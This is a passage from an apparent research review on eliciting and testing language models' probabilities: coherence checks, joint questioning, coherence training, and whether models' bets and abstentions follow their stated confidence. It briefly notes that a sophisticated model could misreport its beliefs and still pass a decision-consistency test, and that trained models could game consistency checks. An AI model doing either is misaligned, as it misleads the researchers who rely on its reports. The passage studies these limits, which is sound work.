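All seven models did well on simpler checks. Their probabilities for the hidden possibilities, such as a careful or careless newspaper, typically added up to within 2 points of 100%. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* reports that forecasting agents built on 2026 models, which research each question before answering, rarely fail crude logical checks. In 2024, by contrast, o1-mini failed most checks on the probabilities of an event and its opposite.

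Newer models are only part of the explanation, because in Potash's test the same models became less coherent when the evidence was vaguer. Some problems described a chain of linked claims and gave every probability as a number. Others of the same type used words such as "usually", so the model had to choose its own numbers in each conversation. Replacing numbers with words raised the average gap from 0.01 to 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol, from 0.17 to 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 0.38 to 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

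The same thing seems to happen when a model has to rely on uncertain memories. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* put equivalent and opposite claims to Qwen2.5-7B in two formats, one in Russian and one in English. The model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities. When it was asked which of two mountains is higher or which of two rivers is longer, the median arbitrage profit was between 0.43 and 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5 for a pair of answers. The model was often nearly certain of opposite answers in different conversations, so neither answer was a good report of a stable belief.

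Sometimes a model's answers contradict each other because it answered a different question from the one asked, not because its beliefs conflict. One of Potash's problems asked how likely a battery was to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly, regardless of which production line had made it. DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 67.35%, which is the rate among batteries that had actually been charged slowly, most of which came from the better line. Its other answers were all correct and implied 60.5%, so it had the right information but ignored the word "regardless".

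Contradictions are still a useful warning. In every model that Potash tested, direct answers with a large gap had errors 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as those of coherent answers. This is partly unavoidable, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

### Does a joint answer reveal a better belief?

Asking GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events at once removed nearly all of its incoherence, and asking questions in a single chat had a similar effect on Gemini and Gemma. *From Prompts to Posteriors* concludes that models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting representation that is shared across separate chats. On this view, a joint question makes the model form a single representation of the situation and base all its answers on it. A simpler possibility is that the model calculates each new probability from the ones it has already written.

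When a chat presents one question at a time, the model answers the first under the same conditions as if it were asked separately, so only the later answers can change. Suppose Gemini had answered the Taiwan questions in one chat and made its second answer fit the first. If asked about a blockade first, it would have given 35% for a blockade and 65% for no blockade. In the opposite order, it would have given 88% for no blockade and 12% for a blockade. The answers within each chat would be coherent, but the probability of a blockade would differ by 23 points between the two chats.

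The contrast between separate and joint chats also doesn't prove that the model lacks a stable belief. Suppose Gemini had a stable belief of 25% and reported it with a random error of around 10 points each time. Its separate answers about an event and its opposite would often fail to add up to 100%. In a single chat, it could make them add up by subtracting its first answer from 100%, even if that answer was off. To rule this out, an experimenter would need to average many separate answers to each question before comparing them. Random error of this kind can't explain the contradictions from GPT-OSS-120B, since that model nearly always gave the same answer when asked the same question again.

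Listing every question in the prompt before the model answers is more promising, because the model can consider the whole range of outcomes first. But the model could also get coherent answers by choosing four numbers for the four bins, well or badly, and adding them up to get the rest. Andrews and Sarkar's other pairings support this second explanation. Asking about two events together made answers more coherent when the events were opposites, whose probabilities must sum to 1, but less coherent when they were only loosely related. If thinking about more of the distribution generally made forecasts more stable, pairing loosely related events should have helped a little too. Lei and Cooper's jointly listed curves also support this explanation, since they were more consistent but fitted the evidence less well.

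The probabilities from a multiple-choice question add up to 100% by construction, so their sum is not evidence that the model is coherent. In *Beyond Calibration*, the probability of the same answer differed by an average of 9 percentage points between the multiple-choice and yes-or-no formats.

Four experiments could help to tell a better belief from tidier numbers:

- **Reverse the order.** If the chance of a blockade is the same whichever question comes first, the model isn't just fitting its second answer to its first.
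- **Change a visible answer.** The experimenter edits the chat so that the model appears to have said 55% instead of 35%. A model that then gives 45% to the opposite event is completing a sum. One that gives about 65%, or points out the mistake, has some other basis for its answer.
- **Show every event but ask for one number.** Each of 14 new chats lists all the events and requests the probability of just one. The model can consider the whole range but can't see its answers from the other chats. If the arbitrage profit stays near zero, visible numbers aren't needed.
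- **Ask something new.** The experimenter uses the joint answers and the separate answers to predict a further judgment from a new chat, such as the chance of a return above 0.5. The better predictor is closer to whatever the model relies on when nobody has lined up the questions.

No single result would be conclusive. A model might accept an edited 55% because it assumes it had a good reason for giving that number earlier, and it might pass the third test by repeating the same calculation in every chat. The fourth test is the most direct, especially if the new judgment is a choice rather than another probability.

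Even if the joint forecast were more accurate, that would not settle which answers better reflect the model's beliefs. Working through 14 events may bring out information the model did not use at first, as searching memory twice for two bounds may do for people. The joint forecast could then be the better one to use, even though the separate answers better predict the model's answers in an ordinary conversation about one event.

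### Repairing answers and training models

Paleka and colleagues tested whether making GPT-4o mini's forecasts coherent would also make them more accurate. They generated questions related to the original one, adjusted all the forecasts to be coherent, and kept the adjusted forecast for the original question. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other rules, and they did not reliably become more accurate. Adjusting forecasts to be coherent lowers the total squared error across all the related questions, but it can still raise the error on any one of them.

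Repairs based on judgment have done better. FutureSearch gives the example of a forecaster who assigns an 8% chance to Russia invading a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance to it invading Austria. These numbers are consistent with the laws of probability, but they imply that if Russia invades any of these countries, it will very likely invade Austria. A reviewing model corrected implausible combinations like this in the forecasts of nine agents. The agents whose forecasts needed the least correction were generally the most accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The corrections improved the Brier scores of all nine, four of them significantly, though by no more than about 0.003. But the reviewer needed to know something about Russia and Austria to make such a correction, so some of the improvement may come from its knowledge rather than from consistency.

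Training could go further than repairing a model's answers, by changing how it produces them. Andrews and Sarkar suggest rewarding a model for a whole set of answers, with arbitrage profit as an exact score, or otherwise encouraging it to reason through related events before answering about one. Some proposed systems would depend on such training. Potash discusses one of them, Scientist AI, which is LawZero's design for a system that predicts without pursuing goals. It can reach an answer by averaging over possible explanations, so contradictions that persist when questions are reworded would carry over into its predictions. Its training would penalise inconsistent probabilities.

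*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* shows that training can make a model's probabilities more coherent, but sometimes by making them less accurate. It trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions of fact and added a penalty equal to the profit an opponent could make from pairs of related answers. On new content, the median profit from an event and its opposite was 0.003, compared with 0.331 after training on the facts alone. But two of the four runs achieved this by losing accuracy, which fell to chance on questions about chains of comparisons. Training had pushed some models towards 50% for everything and others towards extreme answers that agreed with each other but not with the facts.

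Adding a second penalty, for errors on statements known to be true or false, mostly solved this problem. Eight of ten runs avoided collapse, and average accuracy on facts was 85%, compared with 83% for models trained without either penalty. The training also improved coherence on a rule it had not targeted, which links three comparisons such as A above B, B above C and A above C. This is some evidence that coherence can spread to related judgments. But the models answered 91% of the questions about chains of comparisons correctly, against 94% without the penalties, so the result doesn't show that their reasoning improved. The method was less stable in a model with 7 billion parameters, where accuracy on facts fell to 51% in one of four runs.

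*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* asked six small models for probabilities before mentioning any payoffs, then trained them to keep those probabilities and choose accordingly once payoffs appeared. The models became much more coherent, including on subjects absent from the training. Because the training target was each model's own probabilities rather than the correct answers, this approach may preserve more of what an experimenter wants to measure. But agreement between a trained model's stated probability and its decision is no longer independent evidence that the probability was its belief, since the model has learned to produce that agreement.

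The same problem affects every consistency check that becomes a training target. Before training, a model that gives coherent answers in many separate conversations probably has some common basis for them. Afterwards, it may instead have learned to give bland answers, extreme answers or answers that fit a familiar type of question. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to every question passes several of their checks, and suggest using an opponent that keeps looking for new checks the model will fail. An experimenter can also keep entire types of rule out of training and test accuracy alongside coherence. A failed check remains as informative as before, since the model gave inconsistent answers despite being trained not to.

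Coherence is better evidence that a model's probabilities share a common basis when nobody has trained the model to be coherent. Andrews cites work by Chandak and colleagues, who rewarded a model only for forecasting real events accurately and found that its answers also became more consistent on Paleka and colleagues' checks.

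## Do models bet and act on the probabilities they state?

A model's probabilities can agree with one another without affecting what it does. To test whether they do affect it, researchers ask the model for a probability and then offer it a bet, or another choice in which mistakes are penalized. They usually compare its choices with those of an expected-value maximizer, which always takes the option with the highest average payoff. People often fall short of this standard. In the games described earlier, they chose the best response to their own stated beliefs between 52% and 89% of the time.

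### Betting against a market

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, made the most direct comparison. They tested seven models on 366 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small).

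The researchers elicited each belief in two ways. For verbalized confidence, the model analysed the question and wrote down a probability. For the second measure, the model answered only "T" or "F", and the researchers divided the probability of "T" by the combined probability of both letters.

A separate prompt gave the model $100 to bet and a market price for each side. On the revenue question, Yes cost 45.4 cents per dollar of payout, so a dollar bet on Yes would return $2.20 if the event happened. A dollar bet on No would return $1.83 if it didn't. The prompt included a warning that the market might be wrong and instructions for the model to form its own estimate and bet accordingly.

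Suppose a model had stated a 60% probability of Yes. A dollar bet on Yes would then return 0.60 × $2.20, or $1.32, on average, and a dollar bet on No would return 0.40 × $1.83, or $0.73. An expected-value maximizer would bet the whole $100 on Yes. Pal and colleagues also ran a version with logarithmic utility, which favours smaller bets. If the model's probability p is above the price q, the best bet in that version is a share (p − q)/(1 − q) of the money, which is about $27 in this example. Yes is the better side in both versions.

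Whichever measure of belief was used, no model put more than 79% of its bets on the side that its belief favoured, and the GPT models bet against their own beliefs most of the time. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bet, on average, than betting nothing would have been.

Random variation can explain some of the mismatch between bets and stated probabilities. If a model states 50%, the price is 45%, and its next estimate varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, that estimate will fall below the price about 31% of the time. But two noisy draws from one belief should still fall on the same side of the price at least half the time, as the formula from Wolff and Folli's model implies. Noise alone therefore can't explain why the GPT models usually bet against their stated probabilities. The bets were also stable, with a correlation of around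 90% between the sides each model chose in the two utility versions.

Learning from the market price is not a good explanation either. A model that lowers its estimate from 60% to 50% after seeing a price of 45.4% should bet less, but still on Yes. It would have a reason to bet on No only if its estimate fell below 45.4%.

Good calibration did not prevent the mismatch between models' stated probabilities and their bets. Across four versions of the betting experiment, the rank correlation between calibration and consistency ranged from −0.46 to 0.25. With only seven models, correlations of this size could easily be due to chance, so they don't show that calibration makes a model less consistent. Calibration can't guarantee consistent bets because it measures only how closely stated probabilities match outcomes.

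Two further experiments found milder mismatches. In one, the models could use a reliable search tool when they were unsure about trivia questions. They generally searched more when their confidence was lower, but Mistral's written confidence and Llama's token probabilities had almost no relationship to how often they searched. In the other, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini defended their confident answers more consistently than the other models, while the Gemini models did no better than the small open models.

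### Penalties for wrong answers

A model doesn't need to know market odds to choose between answering and abstaining. In the abstention test by Wang and colleagues, described earlier, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost λ points, with λ varied from 0.1 to 100. They tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.2. The questions came from school mathematics, graduate-level science and Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects.

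GPT-5 mini's stated confidence averaged 67% on Humanity's Last Exam. At that confidence, an expected-value maximizer would answer if the penalty for a wrong answer were 1 point, because answering would be worth 0.67 − 0.33 = 0.34 points. If the penalty were 10 points, the maximizer would abstain, because answering would be worth 0.67 − 3.3 = −2.63 points.

The models barely changed their behaviour as the penalty rose. The table covers penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam. At these penalties, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. The last column, calculated from Wang and colleagues' results, shows the average distance between the stated confidence and the break-even point when the model made the wrong choice.

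| Model | Average stated confidence | Choices that fit the stated confidence | Average distance from break-even in the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 94% | 49% | 5 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | 14 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | 21 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 76% | 12% | 20 points |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | 46 points |

Rounding or small errors in stated confidence could explain most of Qwen's mismatches, but not GPT-5 nano's, because it kept answering questions on which it had stated about a 50% chance of being right.

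The stated confidence was nevertheless informative. When Wang and colleagues discarded Gemini 3 Flash's answers from least to most confident, the accuracy of the remaining answers averaged 53% over all cut-offs. Its accuracy on all the answers was about 39%, judging by its average confidence and calibration error. Using each model's stated confidence to decide whether it should answer or abstain raised the average score of all ten. On the hardest test with high penalties, though, every score was still below zero, the score for always abstaining, because the stated confidence was too high.

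The prompt may have been part of the problem, since it told models to "provide your best answer" while also letting them abstain. Adding an instruction to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. But Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that wording can matter a great deal, at least in small models.

Moon tested twelve versions of four open models (OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3) with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Abstaining earned t points, a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one earned 0. With t at 0.75, a model that is 60% confident should abstain, because answering earns only 0.60 points on average. The models abstained on 20% of questions at that t. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage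 point. A model that starts to abstain often may therefore be responding to the format of the prompt rather than to its own uncertainty.

### Staking a fictional currency

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) tested whether the size of a bet reveals how confident a model is. Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking predicted whether each of six other models had answered each of 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly. In the control version, they only said yes or no. In the betting version, they started with a million LLMCoin, a fictional currency, and staked between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds. They learned the results after each of the first three rounds of 25 questions.

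If a predictor thinks a model has a 60% chance of being right, it expects to gain 20 coins (0.60 × 100 − 0.40 × 100) by staking 100 on "correct". The expected gain is proportional to the stake, so an expected-value maximizer stakes as much as possible on its surest predictions. It could afford about ten maximum bets in the first round and would put a single coin on nearly everything else. The models spread their money much more widely, and only 170 of the 5,400 stakes were 40,000 coins or more.

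Betting raised accuracy from 79.1% to 81.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. But larger stakes went with more accurate predictions:

| Stake in coins | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 74% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 99% |

The stakes clearly carried information that a yes or no leaves out, but they may not show how confident the predictors were about particular questions. Four of the six models answered at least 90% of the questions correctly, and the other two answered 22% and 38% correctly. Always predicting success for the four strong models and failure for the two weak ones would have been right 86% of the time, more often than the predictors were. A predictor could therefore have placed its largest bets well just by recognizing the strong models. Accuracy also rose from 75% to 87% over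 the rounds, as the predictors gained more money to stake. This would link large stakes to accuracy even if confidence played no part.

Todasco did not ask for probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether a stated 60% and a stated 90% lead to different stakes. It does suggest that a model's choices can be informative even when they are far from those of an expected-value maximizer.

### Choices that follow the stated number

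Not every experiment found a large gap between the probabilities models state and the decisions they make. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) offered models nine programming contracts in a row. For each one, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. An accepted contract earned $1 if the model succeeded and lost $1 if it failed. At a stated probability of 60%, the expected value of accepting is $0.60 − $0.40 = $0.20, so a model that maximizes expected value would accept.

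The models came from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning switched off for the models that have it. Their stated probabilities strongly predicted their decisions, and the decisions were approximately rational given those probabilities and some risk aversion. The models still made less profit than they could have because they were overconfident. Each contract had a 50% chance of being one the model could complete, but the models' average stated chance of success stayed above 50% even after they had seen their own failures.

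This is a more lenient test than changing the penalty. With fixed stakes, any cut-off on the stated probability is consistent with some attitude to risk. For example, a model that accepts bets only above 80% might weight a $1 loss four times as heavily as a $1 gain. The model also gave its probability and its decision in the same conversation, so it could have adjusted one to match the other.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) varied the instructed threshold and also found that confidence influences choices. The threshold had a marked effect on whether an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained, and so did the model's confidence, which was measured beforehand with no option to abstain. When its confidence was 80%, the model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of about 67%, whereas an expected-value maximizer would switch from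 answering to abstaining at 80%.

Risk aversion may not explain why the Qwen model was more cautious than its confidence justified. If its answers at 80% confidence are right only 67% of the time, it may have been acting on a more accurate estimate than the one the experimenters measured. The same explanation could apply to Claude Sonnet 3.5 in the contract experiment. It learned to accept only about half the contracts, but its stated chance of success fell much less than its acceptance rate.

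### What can explain a mismatch?

If the stated number is wrong and the bet reflects a better estimate, the bet should help predict what happens. Yamin and colleagues tested this by training one statistical model to predict outcomes from the stated probability and another that also used the language model's action, then comparing the two. Suppose a language model states 60% for 100 events and bets on half of them. If 75% of the events it bets on happen but only 45% of the others do, its bets contain information that its stated probabilities don't. If 60% of the events in each group happen, the bets add no information. The test requires known outcomes, so it can't yet be applied to Pal and colleagues' bets on questions such as the one about revenue in 2027.

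A model's bet can also contradict its earlier stated probability when both are honest, because describing the stakes may change the model's estimate. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* measured this effect in six small models, three from the Gemma 4 family and three from Qwen3.5. Before any training, when the models answered without reasoning, adding payoffs to the same evidence moved their stated probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points beyond what random variation would produce.

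But a changed belief can't explain a choice that contradicts a probability stated in the same reply. One case in that study described a student who might drop out. The penalty was 100 for giving support that turned out to be unnecessary and 1,000 for failing to help a student who then dropped out. A model that states a 20% chance of dropping out should therefore offer support, because the expected penalty is 80 (0.80 × 100) for offering it and 200 (0.20 × 1,000) for doing nothing. Without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of each model's choices contradicted the probability it had just stated. Prompting the models to reason in writing cut this to between 5% and 8% in three of the larger ones, which suggests that those models could apply the penalties but often didn't when they answered at once.

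Moon told models the probability that their answer was right, so they didn't have to estimate it themselves. A model told "70%" should give the answer when abstaining earns 0.5 points and abstain when it earns 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following this rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the reward for abstaining, the twelve small models averaged 0.04. Two larger ones, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own answers, raising the reward from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only about 3 percentage points, so being able to use a supplied probability didn't mean that they used their own.

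A different utility function could explain some mismatches between models' stated probabilities and their actions, but not the main ones. Risk aversion can make a bet smaller, but it can't make the unfavourable side of a market better, so it doesn't explain why Pal and colleagues' models bet on the wrong side. In the abstention test, a model might value answering for its own sake, perhaps because its training rewarded answers more than admissions of ignorance. But when the penalty for a wrong answer is 100 points, a model that is 67% confident loses 32 points on average by answering, so it would have to value answering itself at more than 32 times the reward for being right. And in Moon's small models, a single line about the format was enough to overcome any such preference. More plausibly, these models were following habits of answering or abstaining and gave the points little weight.

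Pal and colleagues tested whether models could handle the arithmetic of odds by having them bet on a fair coin when the market price implied a 25% or 75% chance of heads. Every model except Gemma chose the right side both times, so most models could compare a probability of 50% with a price.

The coin check can miss the common mistake of betting on the more likely outcome instead of the underpriced one, because heads and tails are equally likely. Suppose a model states 80% for an event that the market prices at 90%. By its own estimate, a dollar bet on Yes returns $0.89 on average (0.80/0.90), while a dollar bet on No returns $2 (0.20/0.10), so it should bet on No. The urn control suggested earlier, with an 80% chance of drawing red, would expose a model that always bets on the more likely outcome if red were priced at 90%.

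The mismatch between stated probabilities and choices probably has different causes in different experiments. There is good evidence that small models that answer without reasoning fail to apply the payoffs. In the abstention test, the models' stated confidence was too high, and they also hardly changed their choices when the penalty changed. The market bets are harder to explain, because GPT-4o and the Gemini models passed the coin check but still often bet on the wrong side. They may have made a different estimate when they saw the market, or backed the more likely outcome regardless of its price. Asking for a probability again in the betting reply would help distinguish these explanations. If the new probability fits the bet, the model has changed its estimate, and otherwise it has misused the odds.

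### Do newer models show the same gap?

The gap seems to be smaller in stronger models, but it hasn't clearly disappeared. Moon describes a test by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, unlike most of the models in the penalty experiments. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, which fitted one belief to sixteen kinds of answer, found that how a choice was framed, including as a bet, had little effect on the strongest models.

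Those results don't directly show how newer models would do in the market experiment, which used models that are now old. No one appears to have repeated that experiment, or Wang and colleagues' penalty test, with the strongest models of late 2026. The results for the small Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models show that recent models can still contradict themselves when they answer without reasoning. A newer model's performance may therefore depend on its size and on whether it works through the payoffs, so an experimenter should test the particular model and prompt before treating the model's bets as evidence of its beliefs.

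## Which question best measures the belief behind a model's answers?

Suppose a model gives an event a 60% chance but bets against it at even odds. The mismatch doesn't show which answer is closer to what the model believes, or whether a single belief lies behind both. Comparing question formats therefore requires an account of what counts as a model's belief, and a way to estimate it without relying on the answer being tested.

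### What would count as one belief?

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* takes a version of interpretationism from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. On this view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. For example, a model believes that a patient is probably ill if making this assumption lets us correctly predict that it will state a high probability, recommend a test and accept a bet on illness at fair odds. If each answer needs its own explanation, the model has no single belief to measure.

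Suppose a pattern in a model's internal activity marks sentences as true or false, or as more or less likely. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets four criteria for calling that pattern a belief. It should be accurate on questions the model can be expected to know about. It should be coherent, which includes staying the same when a sentence is rephrased. It should be uniform, so that one way of reading it works for statements about cities as well as numbers. Finally, the model should use it when it generates text. A pattern can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

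No single criterion is enough. Earlier researchers trained a probe to tell true sentences from false ones, and it was right more than 80% of the time on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. Coherence is also too easy to satisfy, because a pattern that marked what most Westerners believe would be about as coherent as one that marked the truth.

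Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that bets can reveal a model's beliefs, because the model has no real stake in them. But an unpaid bet is still a choice that we should be able to predict from the model's beliefs, and the criterion of use requires choices of some kind. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also consider both internal representations and dispositions to act.

Keeling and Street (2024) are more sceptical in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. They consider it plausible that language models have degrees of belief, but argue that the usual methods may fail to measure them. One reason they give is that a written confidence is a random draw from several numbers the model could have produced. They also share Lin and colleagues' objection that token probabilities apply to the wording of a claim, not to the claim itself.

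Another problem with repeated sampling is that its results depend on the user's settings. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 75% and "no" 25% at a temperature of 1, so the odds are 3 to 1. Temperature T raises the odds to the power 1/T. At a temperature of 0.5 they become 9 to 1, and the model answers "yes" 90% of the time. At a temperature of 2 it answers "yes" about 63% of the time. What the model has learned is the same in all three cases. Keeling and Street suggest sampling at a temperature of 1 without discarding unlikely tokens, which leaves the learned probabilities unchanged. But they point out that even then, nobody has explained why the spread of answers should reliably reflect a degree of belief.

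This argument is strongest against a method used on its own. A written probability is harder to dismiss as a by-product of how the model generates text if it also predicts the model's decisions in other conversations.

### Does a decision reveal more than the stated probability?

The test that Yamin and colleagues published in February 2026, mentioned earlier in connection with bets, checks whether a model's decisions help to predict outcomes once its stated probability is known. Let p be the stated probability that a patient has a disease, a the model's decision, and θ the truth (1 if the patient has the disease, 0 if not). If p is the belief behind the decision, then:

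- P(θ = 1 | p, a) = P(θ = 1 | p)

A cautious model may treat more patients than a bold one, and a model may sometimes choose at random, but neither habit depends on whether a particular patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues proved that the condition holds for a wide class of roughly rational decision makers, whatever they value. They also require that, as p rises, choices shift towards the actions that are worth more if the patient is ill.

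The experiment covered heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children, with 200 cases for each. The models were GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each model gave a probability in one conversation and, in another, diagnosed the disease, ruled it out or declined to decide.

In all 16 combinations of model and disease, the decisions contained some information about the outcome that the stated probability lacked. Adding the decision to a statistical prediction of who was ill cut the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and by 5–6% for the others. Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not remove this extra information. The decisions mostly moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose, with the clear exception of Llama 4 Scout on fever.

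A model can fail this test just because its stated probabilities are imprecise. Suppose it correctly believes that half of its patients have a 50% chance of being ill and the other half 70%, but it writes "60%" for everyone. If it diagnoses the disease only in the 70% group, it fails the test even though its beliefs guide its decisions, because its stated probability doesn't distinguish the two groups. Random variation between replies would have a similar effect and may explain the small discrepancies in the stronger models.

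A model can also pass without holding the stated belief. Yamin and colleagues describe an agent that acts at random and states random probabilities. It passes because its decisions contain no information about the outcome, so they add nothing to the stated probabilities. They add that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass.

A separate coherence check compared each model's probability of disease with the average of its probabilities for patients with and without some further characteristic. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this check, so the two kinds of test can rank models differently.

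### One number behind sixteen answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, from September 2026, avoids treating any one answer as the belief. Its researchers asked for 16 answers about each case and looked for a single number that could predict them all. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- Kidney disease: does a patient, described by age, weight, medical history and so on, have chronic kidney disease?
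- Werewolf: is a given player secretly a werewolf, judging by what another player could see in the transcript of this game of deception?
- Social science: did the average outcome of a survey experiment come out higher in condition A than in condition B?

Three of the 16 prompts asked for a judgment of probability, as a number, a choice among five ranges, or a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Another asked for an ordinary decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 stated the terms of the decision in three ways, at four levels each. For kidney disease and a break-even probability of 20%, the terms were:

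| Version | Terms of the decision |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen the patient if the chance of disease is at least 20% |
| Costs | Failing to screen a sick patient costs 4 times as much as screening a healthy one |
| Bet | Gain 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 point if not, or decline the bet |

A bet that gains r points or loses 1 breaks even when the probability of winning is 1/(r + 1). For r = 2, 4, 9 and 19, the break-even probabilities were 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. A model that maximizes its expected score should therefore make the same choice in all three versions.

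The latent belief is a number z between 0 and 1 for each case. For every yes-or-no decision j, the chance that the model says yes depends on z through a simple curve:

- logit P(yes to j) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z), where logit(z) = ln[z/(1 − z)] and βⱼ is positive

A large β means the model switches sharply from no to yes as its belief rises, and a small β means its choices are noisy. The model's fitted threshold is the belief at which it is equally likely to say yes or no, where logit(z) = −αⱼ/βⱼ. If α is 4.16 and β is 3 for the bet in the table, the threshold is 20%, and the model accepts the bet 83% of the time when its belief is 30% and 8% of the time when its belief is 10%. Lowering α to 2.54 would raise the threshold to 30%. The stated probability varies around the model's belief z and equals it on average.

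The researchers estimated these curves from one set of cases. For each new case, they inferred z from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the others. They predicted decisions from probability judgments and vice versa.

The study tested nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, all of which now have newer successors. One measure of success was concordance, which is how often the prediction correctly orders two cases in which the model gave different answers to the same prompt. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60–90% of the variation in their answers. The weaker models were much less predictable.

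A single latent number per case seems to have been enough, since using two numbers or more flexible curves made almost no difference to the predictions. For the best models, the method also worked for domains and versions of the decision that were left out of the fitting. For example, curves fitted to thresholds and costs predicted the bets well.

The answers could be related without a belief behind them, because all 16 depend on the same description. If the patient is 70 and has high blood pressure, every answer may shift towards illness, and z may measure only a vague impression of how sick the patient looks. But a vague impression wouldn't be enough for a model to distinguish a 10% threshold from a 20% one. GPT-5.6 Terra's fitted thresholds were close to the ones in its instructions, which is better evidence that it used something like a probability. Weaker models' choices also rose with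 z, but their fitted thresholds were often far from the instructed ones.

### How much does one stated probability capture?

For the best models, a single stated probability predicted the other answers almost as well as the full set of answers did, which is the most useful result for choosing a question format. The researchers predicted each remaining answer twice, first from the stated probability alone and then from all the answers except the one they were predicting. For these models, the stated probability achieved more than 90% of the full set's predictive performance, counting only concordance above 0.5. If the full set reached a concordance of 0.93 and the stated probability reached 0.89, for example, the share would be 0.39/0.43, or 91%. For weak models the share was considerably lower, and the full set didn't predict well either.

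Since 13 of the 15 answers to be predicted were decisions, this result mostly concerns what a model chooses rather than whether it can repeat a number. Pal and colleagues, by contrast, found that older models often bet against their stated beliefs. In the new tests, too, weaker models often needed a higher latent probability to say yes when the prompt described a bet than when it described an equivalent threshold or cost. This effect, which could be a form of risk aversion, was largely absent in the strongest models.

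Part of the method could favour the stated probability, because that answer sets the scale of z. Suppose a model acts on a belief of 20% but always writes "30%" in such cases. The fitted z will be 30%, and a model that correctly screens patients from 20% upwards will seem to be using a threshold of 30%. The fit would attribute an error in the written number to the decisions. This matters when researchers compare the fitted thresholds with the instructed ones, but it can't explain why bets had higher thresholds than the other versions, since all three share one scale.

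The choice of scale has less effect on the 90% figure. If a model exaggerates every probability in the same way, the cases stay in the same order, and each decision has its own α and β to adjust for the exaggeration.

A bigger limitation is that the figure doesn't compare a stated probability with a well-designed series of bets. One bet gives only a yes or a no, while a stated probability can distinguish 12% from 18%, so the direct question has an advantage even if both answers draw on the same belief. In the best models, the decisions together also predicted the probability judgments well. The result supports the claim that a direct question gets most of this information in one reply. Four bets at different odds might do as well, but they would take four replies.

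The prompts may also have brought the answers closer together. Each one told the model to reason before answering, so a capable model could have written out an estimate every time and compared it with the break-even point. The ordinary decisions, such as whether to screen a patient, are a better test of whether the same estimate affects the model's choice when nobody has asked for one.

That estimate can also change from one conversation to the next. The researchers had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write several separate lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. Differences between the lines of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the stated probabilities. The models' decisions were also easier to predict from answers that followed the same reasoning. If a model reaches different conclusions in two conversations, its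 answers may therefore contradict each other and still both accurately reflect its beliefs.

All of these events either happened or didn't, so the study provides little evidence about medians and intervals. Researchers could extend the method by fitting two latent numbers to each unknown quantity, one for the centre of the belief and one for its spread. They could then see whether a stated median, a pair of bounds, a few stated probabilities or a series of over/under bets best predicted the remaining answers.

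### Is stated confidence about truth or commitment?

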